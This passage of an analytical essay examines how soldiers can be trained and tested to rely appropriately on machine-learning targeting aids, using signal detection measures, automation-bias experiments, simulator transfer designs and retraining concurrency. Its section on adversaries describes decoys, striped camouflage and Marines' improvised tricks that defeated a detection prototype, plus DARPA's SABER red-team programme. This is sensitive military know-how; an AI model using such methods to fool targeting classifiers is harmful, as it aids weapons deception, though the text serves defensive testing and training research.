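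Researchers could train one group of soldiers on a perfect aid and another on an aid that made the real model's logged errors, wait several months, and then test both groups in real vehicles on a range with known targets. The experiment would need many soldiers, because each can experience a first failure only once. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20 to 5 per cent, the researchers would need about 75 soldiers in each group, more than three times the size of the groups in the 2012 experiment.

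## Measuring whether operators rely on a targeting aid to the right degree

Calibrated reliance depends on which of a targeting aid's outputs a soldier accepts and which the soldier rejects. An army that compared trained soldiers with a control group could not measure it by asking soldiers how much they trust the aid or by counting how many pass the course.

### Trust ratings and pass marks

Lee and See (2004) conclude in *Trust in Automation* that trust is an attitude that guides reliance but does not completely determine it. The Berlin students' behaviour after an early failure fits this conclusion. A gunner who distrusts an aid may follow it anyway because there is no time to search by hand. A trust rating also describes the aid as a whole, so two gunners can both give it seven out of ten even though one accepts every label and the other checks the labels that appear in haze.

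Trust ratings can also be hard to shift predictably. In one experiment, 22 drone operators used a hypothetical target identification system with either high or low reliability. The researchers wanted a dependable way to produce different levels of trust for later studies, but reliability affected trust ratings less than they had predicted, and the effect seemed to depend on how tired the operators were.

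Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty of the studies also collected ratings, such as confidence or trust. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

A different weakness of a course pass rate is that trainees can pass on the aid's accuracy alone. Suppose the aid labels 80 of 100 targets correctly and the pass mark is 75. A gunner who accepts every label scores 80 and passes without looking at the pictures. If the developers improve the aid until it labels 95 correctly, the same gunner scores 95. The rate at which trainees agree with the aid is no better a measure, because it counts agreement with right and wrong labels alike.

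### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that a pass mark mixes together. One is how well a person can tell right advice from wrong. The other is how willing the person is to accept advice of any kind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to AI advice by defining two rates:

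H = share of right advice that the person accepts

F = share of wrong advice that the person accepts

The function z converts each rate into a distance on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and the response bias c are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The measure c is negative for a person who tends to accept advice and positive for one who tends to reject it.

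Suppose an operator practises in a simulator with an aid that is right on 80 of 100 targets. Each target has only two possible labels, so rejecting the aid's advice gives the right answer exactly when the advice is wrong. The operator takes a test before the training and another afterwards.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right calls accepted, of 80 | 76 (95%) | 64 (80%) |
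| Wrong calls rejected, of 20 | 5 (25%) | 11 (55%) |
| Wrong calls accepted, of 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Response bias, c | −1.16 | −0.36 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 81 | 75 |

After training, the operator's correct decisions have fallen from 81 to 75, which is fewer than the operator would get by accepting everything. The operator doubts the aid more, but d′ has not changed, so the operator is no better at telling the aid's mistakes from its correct recommendations. The training school could still truthfully report that the operator now catches more than twice as many of the aid's mistakes.

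An operator with a d′ of 0.97 cannot do much better than 81 correct decisions with this aid, no matter how readily they accept its advice. If the operator still accepted 76 of the aid's right calls but rejected 11 of its wrong ones, d′ would rise to about 1.77 and correct decisions to 87.

Whether the extra doubt is harmful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The training led the operator to accept six fewer wrong labels and reject twelve more right ones. If accepting a wrong label does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the operator is more useful after the training, despite the lower score. This could easily be true when the wrong label is on a friendly vehicle. It is less likely when the wrong label is on a wreck, because accepting it wastes only one round, while rejecting a right label leaves an enemy tank free to fire. An army has to decide how harmful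 each mistake is before it can define the right degree of reliance.

The pattern in the example may be common. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same formulas to compare 290 people who judged whether a text contained a theme, with or without several forms of AI help. Its title suggests that people can perform similarly but differ in bias.

But one test of 100 targets gives only a rough estimate for one operator. With only 20 wrong calls by the aid, the 95 per cent interval around the first d′ of 0.97 runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.7. An instructor could not tell a real improvement from luck unless the improvement was very large. If the aid made one error in 100, the operator would have to judge 2,000 labels to see 20 wrong ones. Testers can reduce the number of labels each operator must judge by including more scenes in which the aid fails, or by pooling results from many operators,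 though pooled results can only be used to assess the course, not an individual operator.

Targets that the aid misses need a separate calculation, which treats the absence of a label as advice that nothing is there. Testers could divide the ground into sectors and record whether the gunner searched each unlabeled sector by hand. H would then be the share of empty unlabeled sectors that the gunner did not search, and F the same share for unlabeled sectors that contained a target. Combining these figures with those for labels would hide the difference between Chen and Terrence's two aids.

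### How much to rely, and when

Accepting a label is weak evidence of reliance if the gunner would have chosen the same label alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that, for AI advice in general, the final decision doesn't show whether a person relied on the advice if their first judgement already matched it. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore measure reliance in cases where the person and the advice disagree, counting how often people who were wrong switch to right advice and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

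Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a more complete measure on the same idea. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI, given that the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- the baseline, which is the score from always following the AI or always following one's own judgement, whichever is better
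- the benchmark, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the case itself, and picks the one more likely to pay off
- the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did

The reliance loss is the benchmark minus the last of these scores, and it measures how much the person loses by following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is that last score minus the person's actual score, and it measures how much the person loses by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

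An invented example shows why the split is useful. A gunner and an aid disagree on 100 targets, and one of them is right each time. The aid is right 45 times in the 50 scenes with good contrast and 15 times in the 50 with poor contrast. Always following the aid gives 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline. Following it only in good contrast gives 80, because the gunner is right in 35 of the poor-contrast scenes. This is the benchmark, and its reliance level is 50 per cent.

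| | Gunner A | Gunner B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the aid in good contrast | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Follows the aid in poor contrast | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Reliance level | 50% | 80% |
| Expected correct decisions | 50 | 68 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.6 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.5 | 0 |

Gunner A relies on the aid exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but performs much worse than gunner B, who relies on it too much. A needs to learn how contrast relates to the aid's errors. B seems to know this already but needs to learn how unreliable the aid is in poor contrast.

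Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions and found that participants were more like gunner A. The original researchers had suspected that participants relied on the AI too much, and they did, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from considering the human's opinion as well. A trainer with an aid like that could simply teach gunners to accept its advice.

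Berger and colleagues found weak discrimination between right and wrong advice in a larger body of data, ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the likelihood of rearrest. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a tendency to reject advice. None of the datasets was military, and the participants could usually take their time, so a gunner under fire may well accept advice too readily.

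This distinction affects the choice between scripted and model-generated failures. Practice with random failures can change how often trainees accept advice, but they need a simulator with good failure agreement to learn when to accept it.

These measures are hard to apply to a targeting aid because they require the operator's own judgement before the advice appears. In twenty of the studies in Raees and Papangelis' review, people decide first and then see the AI's answer. In the ATLAS display, the aid's small image draws the gunner's attention to an object in the first place, so making gunners decide first would change the job. Testers could instead have them judge the same scenes without the aid in an earlier session, if enough time passed for them to forget the pictures. The benchmark is also difficult to calculate for photographs, because almost every scene is unique. Guo and colleagues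 therefore calculate an upper limit from the individual cases and a lower limit from groups of similar ones.

### Experiments with identification aids

Explaining an aid's errors can increase reliance without making it more appropriate. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students initially considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. Courses that teach the causes of a model's errors, as Hawley's team wanted for Patriot, may therefore reassure trainees without helping them recognise the scenes in which the model fails.

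Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that gave soldiers one of two answers, "friend" or "unknown". Like the silence of the Tornado's IFF, an "unknown" may mean an enemy or a friend with faulty equipment. They used response bias to measure reliance and found that participants who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. But a reliability figure mainly helps people decide how often to accept an answer, and it will mislead them if the aid performs worse in the field than in the tests.

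The way an aid is described can influence people even when the description gives no information about its accuracy. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) reports that participants were likely to confirm false targets from a system the researchers had labelled "expert". An earlier analysis of many studies estimated that automation starts to help people at 70 per cent reliability. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that this figure is an average across very different tasks and needs more investigation before anyone applies it to identifying battlefield vehicles.

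*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they received advice after their first answer, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change that answer. The experiment randomized whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

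Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident. But these rates combine switches to right and wrong advice, so they measure willingness to switch, not how often switching was a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

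In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

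This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect a general reluctance to change an answer. Over all rounds with advice, the cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the public 23 per cent. As in the worked example, people who accept less wrong advice can also accept less right advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would suggest that the cadets were no more likely than the public to reject it. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer. It rests on 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the expected total of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524).

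The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested, while the young public sample made almost no distinction. The cadets' habit is sensible, although in this experiment the well-tested source was no more likely to be right. The study cannot show that training caused the difference between the groups, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point, the cadets were already much better at the task in practice (77 per cent correct against 52), and the two surveys took place three years apart. It also could not test reactions to missed targets, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

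A reliance test also has to account for workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which people classified objects on a simulated radar display as hostile or not. The researchers measured correct detections and false alarms separately at different workloads, which is a good model for testing gunners. However, they discarded the results of anyone who completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks, which left 18 of 28 participants. That was reasonable for deciding which cases a machine should pass to a person, but in a test of weapon operators, the results of people who cannot keep up are among the most important.

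### Designs that would show transfer

None of these experiments trained people in a simulator and then tested them on the real system. A study of transfer needs a control group that practises in the same simulator with an aid that never fails. If the control group had no simulator time, the researchers could not tell whether the other group did better because it had seen the aid fail or because it had more practice with the display. The researchers should assign soldiers to the two groups at random and test both groups before training.

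The final test has to use the real aid or its recorded output on real sensor data, because a second simulator, like the one in the stall experiment, could share the first one's errors. Recorded thermal pictures with the fielded model's labels would avoid this problem, and they cost little enough that the test could include hundreds of wrong labels, allowing researchers to estimate d′ with reasonable precision. A smaller test in real vehicles would still be needed to show whether gunners turn the sight or move closer when they are busy.

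The test should include some failures with causes that did not appear in training. Half of the trainees could practise with misses caused by haze and half with misses caused by camouflage nets, and all would then be tested on both. If trainees did better only with the cause they had practised, the course taught them to recognise particular cases. If they also did better with the other cause, they learned something more general. Swapping the causes between the groups keeps the result from simply reflecting that haze is easier to notice than nets.

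In a review of flight trainers, Williges, Roscoe and Williges discuss how to measure original learning, transfer and retention, all of which matter here. A delayed retest measures retention, but the first test also gives soldiers practice in catching the aid's errors. Researchers could avoid this by testing half of each group soon after the course and the other half six months later. They would also need to record how often soldiers used the aid before the later test, and whether anyone told them about its mistakes.

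### The transfer effectiveness ratio

Aviation researchers have a standard measure of what simulator time is worth:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (A − B) / S

where A is the time that people without simulator training need on the real system to reach a set standard, B is the time that simulator-trained people need, and S is the time they spent in the simulator. In one early flight-training experiment, 11 hours in a ground trainer saved 9 hours in the aircraft, a ratio of about 0.8. A ratio below 1 can still save money, because simulator hours usually cost less. A negative ratio would mean that simulator-trained people took longer to reach the standard, which is a sign of negative training.

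The ratio depends on how much simulator time people have already had. If the first five hours save four hours in the vehicle and the next five save one, the overall ratio is 0.5 but the ratio for the second block is 0.2. A training school deciding whether to add another hour needs this incremental ratio, which Povenmire and Roscoe studied in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*.

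For a targeting aid, the larger difficulty is choosing the standard. If gunners qualify by engaging a given number of targets per minute, and the aid works well on the day of the test, a simulator that teaches them to accept every label could get an excellent ratio. The standard would have to include rejecting wrong labels, but that makes A hard to measure. If the aid errs once in 100 labels, gunners training only in the vehicle might take weeks to see enough errors to show that they can catch them. A more practical test would give both groups a fixed amount of training and compare their errors on the real aid, weighting each kind of error by how serious its consequences are. The ratio remains useful for skills such as operating the display, where practice on the vehicle gives frequent feedback.

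### From the simulator to a fielded aid

No public study appears to have followed operators from a simulator to a deployed machine-learning targeting aid and measured how well they distinguished its correct labels from its incorrect ones, though an army may have done so in secret. The closest public work covers separate parts of the problem. West Point cadets judged drawings of aircraft with the help of made-up advice. A US research programme has collected data on soldiers' trust in AI and autonomous weapons at six events, in settings that include virtual and force-on-force exercises, but its analysis was unfinished when it described the work.

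Ordinary use of a fielded aid would not fill the gap by itself. The vehicle's computer could record every label a crew accepted or rejected, but calculating H and F also requires the true identity of each object, which combat records often lack.

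## Exercises and trials in which an adversary deceives the machine

Fog may hide a tank from a targeting aid by chance, but an enemy who wants to deceive the aid chooses a moment when the crew is busy, watches what happens and tries again. The aid in the earlier example missed 10 per cent of targets overall but 40 per cent in poor contrast. An enemy who worked this out would move only in poor contrast, and crews would then face the higher rate even though the aid had not changed.

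A deceiver also learns from the target's response. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a fake radio call he made at Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025. He pretended to be in a trench when his side did not know who held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed that Russians held the trench. A crew that fires at a decoy likewise shows the enemy that the decoy works, and perhaps where the crew is. Maurin, who now runs a decoy company, wants armies to aim deception at automated classifiers as well as commanders, but he says he is proposing the effect on classifiers and has not observed it.

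Decoys show both the model and the gunner a target that is not there, and concealment hides a real target from both. Some patterns and disguises mislead only the model, so a person looking at the same picture might see, for example, a truck with odd paint.

### Decoys that also fool people

In 2022, Ukraine put out wooden copies of its HIMARS rocket launchers. The copies were sometimes indistinguishable from real launchers on Russian drone cameras, and they drew at least ten cruise missiles in a few weeks. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* attributes that figure to an unnamed Ukrainian official cited by the Washington Post. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia uses inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some of them from China.

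Decoys can be very numerous. Britain sends up to 30 for each real vehicle it gives Ukraine, and they look realistic from as close as 25 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Times*, a summary of that newspaper's report. Suppose an aid labels 95 per cent of real vehicles as targets and wrongly accepts half of the decoys. With 30 decoys for each real vehicle, the share of its labels that are on real vehicles is

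0.95 / (0.95 + 30 × 0.5) = 6%

Even if the aid rejected nine decoys out of ten, about three-quarters of its labels would be wrong (the acceptance rates are invented). A gunner could learn almost nothing about this situation from an accuracy figure measured on a test range without decoys. A trainer therefore has to use a roughly realistic proportion of decoys, or vary it and teach crews to ask intelligence staff about it.

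Air-defence crews face a similar problem with decoys. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 per cent decoys. According to Maurin, the decoys look enough like armed drones on radar that defenders treat them as a threat.

A trained gunner will struggle to identify a good decoy by sight alone. Other evidence may help, such as whether the vehicle ever moves or leaves tracks, or how it looks to a different sensor, but people can disagree about that evidence too. In March 2026, Israel published a video of a strike on an Iranian military aircraft, and social media users claimed the aircraft was only a painting on the ground. NDTV's *हेलीकॉप्टर की पेंटिंग, गुब्बारे वाले टैंक* (2026) reports that several experts disputed this because ordinary paint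 could hardly produce the heat signature and shadow in the video.

### Concealment and striped trucks

A well-concealed vehicle is hard for both the gunner and the model to detect. With practice, crews can learn to try another sensor, change position or remember where a vehicle went out of sight. Maurin argues that concealment alone no longer protects moving troops because there are now so many sensors above a battlefield, which is one reason armies also try to mislead the sensors.

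In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold zebra stripes began to appear online. The stripes were probably a response to Ukraine's Hornet attack drones, whose developers trained their recognition software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that striped vehicles no longer resemble the classifier's training images. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of it. The AI experts in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* also expect vivid patterns to stop working soon.

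It is unclear whether the stripes work, and there seems to be no public comparison of how often drones hit striped and plain trucks. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defence institute RUSI, says the effect depends on the sensors, the algorithm and how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras.

The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, doubts that the paint would matter once a human operator had the truck in view. Through a thermal camera, the operator might not even notice it. A trained operator could therefore help most against this kind of deception, because the operator still has good information when the model does not, but only if the operator is looking. If the pattern makes the aid call a truck a tractor, the wrong label still draws the operator's attention to the truck. If the aid reports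 nothing, the operator will find the truck only by searching without a prompt, and in the Berlin experiments practice with wrong diagnoses did not make people search more.

### Eight Marines and a robot

In a US trial, Marines used simple tricks to evade a detection system. The trial was part of Squad X, a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to help infantry detect approaching people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in a 2023 book, based on the recollections of Phil Root, a senior DARPA official. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises the account. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, Root challenged them to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard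 box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system detected none of the eight Marines.

Scharre writes that a human "would have easily seen through" these tricks. He is probably right, but the published accounts do not mention a human lookout for comparison. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that the system was an early prototype and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a much harder environment. The spokesperson gave no figures, and the date of the trial is unclear. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. The sample was also tiny. If attempts were independent, a system that detected 30 per cent of them would still miss eight in a row about 6 per cent of the time, and attempts by Marines who shared a box were hardly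 independent.

The trial is more useful as an example of how to find weaknesses. The Marines knew what the system had learned, because they had acted it out, and they were free to try anything else. Developers designing their own test might instead have chosen people walking in poor light or farther away.

The Marines could not have done this in most simulators, because players can use only the movements and objects that somebody has programmed, and few programmers would think to include a somersault. Live trials are therefore better for discovering tricks, though simulators are better for letting many crews practise against them afterwards.

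### DARPA's red team

A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. In March 2025, DARPA announced a programme to build one for military AI, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER. Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could inspect the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). An enemy rarely has either advantage. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The Marines' tricks are consistent with this, because they were improvised disguises in a trial of a prototype.

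DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes exercises in which a red team will first try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination, then try to make autonomous drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing methods, which gives a baseline for the later ones. It gets no passwords or copies of the model in advance. The exercises also include a working system for retraining the model, so they could show how long a trick keeps working once the defenders respond.

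The red team has to consider several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. A paint pattern that works on one sensor might have no effect on another.

In February 2026, BAE Systems received a SABER contract worth $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and Lockheed Martin received one worth $4.7 million (DARPA, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, award notice, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract and said it would take part in field tests. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling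 the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning before the first exercise. If the schedule started with the February awards, the ground exercise would run from about June 2026 to early 2027 and the drone exercise until late 2027. No results appear to be public.

SABER's stated measures are how much the vehicle slows down, how often the drones fail, and how much time and money each attack takes. The call for proposals does not describe a test of whether a human operator notices the attack. Trainers could still benefit, because the exercises should produce recordings of real models failing under attack. SIGNAL Media lists offices within PEO STRI, the Army's simulator buyer at the time, among DARPA's partners.

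### Simulating a deception

Developers have to give each decoy in a trainer a separate signature for each sensor. The easiest method, copying the simulator's model of a real tank and marking the copy as a decoy in the database, would make the decoy look exactly like a tank in every view and teach trainees that checking is pointless. A decoy that looked right in daylight but had no heat would wrongly teach them that a glance at the thermal image is always enough to tell a decoy from a tank. Some decoys now imitate heat, according to Euromaidan Press. Developers need measurements of actual decoys, preferably captured ones, at different times of day, because a decoy's temperature may follow the sun differently from that of a tank with a warm engine.

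They also need to know how the recognition model responds, so they have to test it on real or rendered decoys. Rendering is especially risky for patterns, because their effect can depend on details that the renderer changes.

A pattern painted on a truck to deceive the model may work outdoors but have no effect in the simulator. The graphics software might store the paint too coarsely, smooth it at a distance or give it slightly wrong colours, and the model would then detect an ordinary truck. A pattern may also work in the simulator, where it can reach the model clean and evenly lit, but fail outdoors because of glare, weather, changing distance and angle, or the camera's processing. DARPA's call for proposals gives these differences as reasons why laboratory results may exaggerate an attack's effect in the field.

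Checking the simulator on ordinary vehicles would not reveal either fault, as these invented detection rates show.

| | Plain trucks | Striped trucks | Effect of the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 90% | 55% | −35 points |
| Simulator A | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Simulator B | 90% | 10% | −80 points |

Both simulators match reality perfectly for plain trucks. Crews who trained on simulator A would think the painted pattern harmless, and crews who trained on simulator B would think the aid useless against it. To find the error, a tester has to photograph a real truck with and without the pattern, render both versions, and compare how much the pattern changes the aid's output in the photographs and in the renderings. A simulator that correctly reproduces the aid's failures in mud and haze may still get the pattern's effect wrong, because an enemy looks for conditions that the developers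 did not test.

### Detection or general suspicion

No public account seems to report scores for how well soldiers coped when an opposing force tried to deceive their machine-learning targeting aid. There is therefore no direct evidence that practice helps operators recognise deception rather than making them doubt everything.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, reports the closest large experiment, a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of the hospital system UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails, which mimic attempts to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Employees who clicked received one of several kinds of training or none. Trained employees fell for later emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.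 The choice of email mattered far more, since under 2 per cent of recipients fell for the least effective message and over 30 per cent for the most effective.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few surprise tests will make people hard to deceive. But most employees spent very little time on the training material, whereas a gunner in a simulator has an instructor and an after-action review. The employees also had no machine advising them, were busy with other jobs and faced no physical danger. The comparison with gunners is distant at best, and a better-taught course might do more.

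Decoys may vary widely, as the emails did, so a crew that catches nine out of ten may have faced nine that were easy to spot. To show that practice helped, a tester would have to use equally difficult deceptions before and after training, or give trained and untrained crews the same ones.

Click rates in phishing tests also cannot show whether trained employees became better judges or just more suspicious, because a person who deletes every email never clicks. A test for gunners should therefore mix decoys and striped trucks with real vehicles that look odd for innocent reasons, such as fresh repairs or a foreign paint scheme. If trained gunners reject more decoys but also more of these real vehicles, their ability to tell the two apart, measured as d′, may not have improved. The test should also include a kind of deception that the course did not cover, since the enemy will probably have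 changed its methods by the time a crew reaches the front.

### Giving the weakness away

With every such exercise, more people learn how to beat the weapon. Soldiers talk about their training and can be captured, and a recording from a training centre could reveal a blind spot the enemy had not found. Trainees might also lose confidence in an aid after watching it fail repeatedly, or prepare only for the tricks they have seen.

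Secrecy also has drawbacks. Patriot's testers knew that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the crews did not learn this in training. An enemy can also discover many tricks without help from a training centre. The Russian truck crews used only paint, and the Marines used only a box and a tree. Hiding a trick from one's own crews has no protective value if an enemy is already using it.

This reply is weaker when the enemy has not discovered the flaw and the developers cannot fix it quickly. An army could reasonably use such a flaw in training only at secure sites, and use invented patterns with scripted model responses elsewhere. Crews training with the invented patterns would still practise noticing when the picture and the label disagree, but they would not learn which real patterns deceive the model.

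Trainees' loss of confidence is easier to deal with, because instructors can pace deceptions like any other staged failure. Instructors also have to withdraw old tricks. Once developers have retrained the model on striped trucks, a crew that still distrusts it whenever stripes appear may be guarding against a weakness the model no longer has.

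## Keeping a simulator in step with a retrained model

Retraining a model on striped trucks may restore its accuracy, but it also makes every simulator of the old model outdated. Armed forces have had a similar problem with aircraft for decades. Their simulators have often lacked what they call concurrency, which means matching the version of the system in use.

### Simulators that lag behind the aircraft

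The Joint Simulation Environment, an F-35 simulator that the US Navy and Air Force run together, is unusually faithful to the aircraft. Its cockpits run a full copy of the jet's flight software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE*. More than 900 pilots used it in two years, according to NAVAIR's *Joint Simulation Environment* (2024), a presentation from the Navy's aviation command.

The simulator's software has still fallen years behind the aircraft's. The fleet received version 30R07 in May 2022. The Air Force planned to open another simulator site, at Nellis in Nevada, by the end of 2025 with F-35 cockpits running 30S02, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. The S marks the simulator's equivalent of an aircraft version, so 30S02 presumably corresponds to 30R02. Testers had already moved on to a version of 30R04 by October 2020, as DOT&E reported at the time. Nellis would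 therefore have opened about three and a half years after 30R07 reached the fleet, with software that testers had moved on from at least five years earlier.

The schedule for catching up has also slipped. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from fiscal 2024, reported that the next simulator version, 30S08, was due to be usable for training by September 2025 and accredited for testing within a year of that. A year later, the programme expected an initial version by December 2025 and accreditation in late 2026 at the earliest. The aircraft's software, 30R08, was also late and had no release date at the end of September 2025. If the simulator is updated first, concurrency will still fail, because pilots will practise with functions that their aircraft do not yet have.

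Older audits attribute outdated simulators more to funding than to technology. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit Report on the Operation and Modification of Flight Simulator Training Devices* (1991) covers 63 simulators. Software updates for the F-14A simulator were up to two years late, and the F-15E simulator's radar and targeting differed significantly from the aircraft's. The services had not funded aircraft and simulator changes together, and $143 million of work on the F-15E simulator was unfunded.

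In 1997 the Air Force described its simulators for four aircraft as "obsolete or grossly non-concurrent", according to GAO's *Service Contract Approach to Aircraft Simulator Training Has Room for Improvement* (2006). It then hired contractors to own the simulators, keep them up to date and charge by the hour. The contractors could earn extra contract years for good performance, but GAO found that the Air Force and Army did not always consider whether the simulators matched the aircraft when they judged that performance. The F-35 programme has a similar problem today. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had ordered only one further simulator release after the one due in 2026.

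The Inspector General could not tell how much the outdated simulators had harmed training, because the services had not always evaluated the effect. The services often made up for the differences between the simulators and the aircraft with extra flying and more time with instructors. Extra time in the real vehicle would help less with a targeting aid whose errors are rare.

### Why a retrained model is harder to follow

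Pilots can see many of the changes in an aircraft. "The buttons and knobs can't be out of place," the simulator's director, Blaine Summers, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Joint Navy-Air Force Simulator Expanding Digital Fighter Jet Training*. Retraining a model, however, doesn't move any buttons. The ATLAS gunner would still see a column of small images, touch one and accept or reject the proposal, but the system would now be wrong about different images.

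Ordinary software updates can also break things without warning. F-35 testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the 30R08 software in fiscal 2025, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. But a tester can describe a broken function in a sentence, and a programmer can usually find its cause. After retraining, the developer can list the pictures added to the training set, but nobody can say which labels will change until someone has run both versions of the model on the same test pictures.

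Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures negative flips as a share of all test cases. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a targeting aid on the same 1,000 pictures. Version one makes 100 errors. Version two fixes 70 of them but makes 40 new ones, so its total falls to 70 errors, with a negative flip rate of 4%.

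| | Version two right | Version two wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Version one wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

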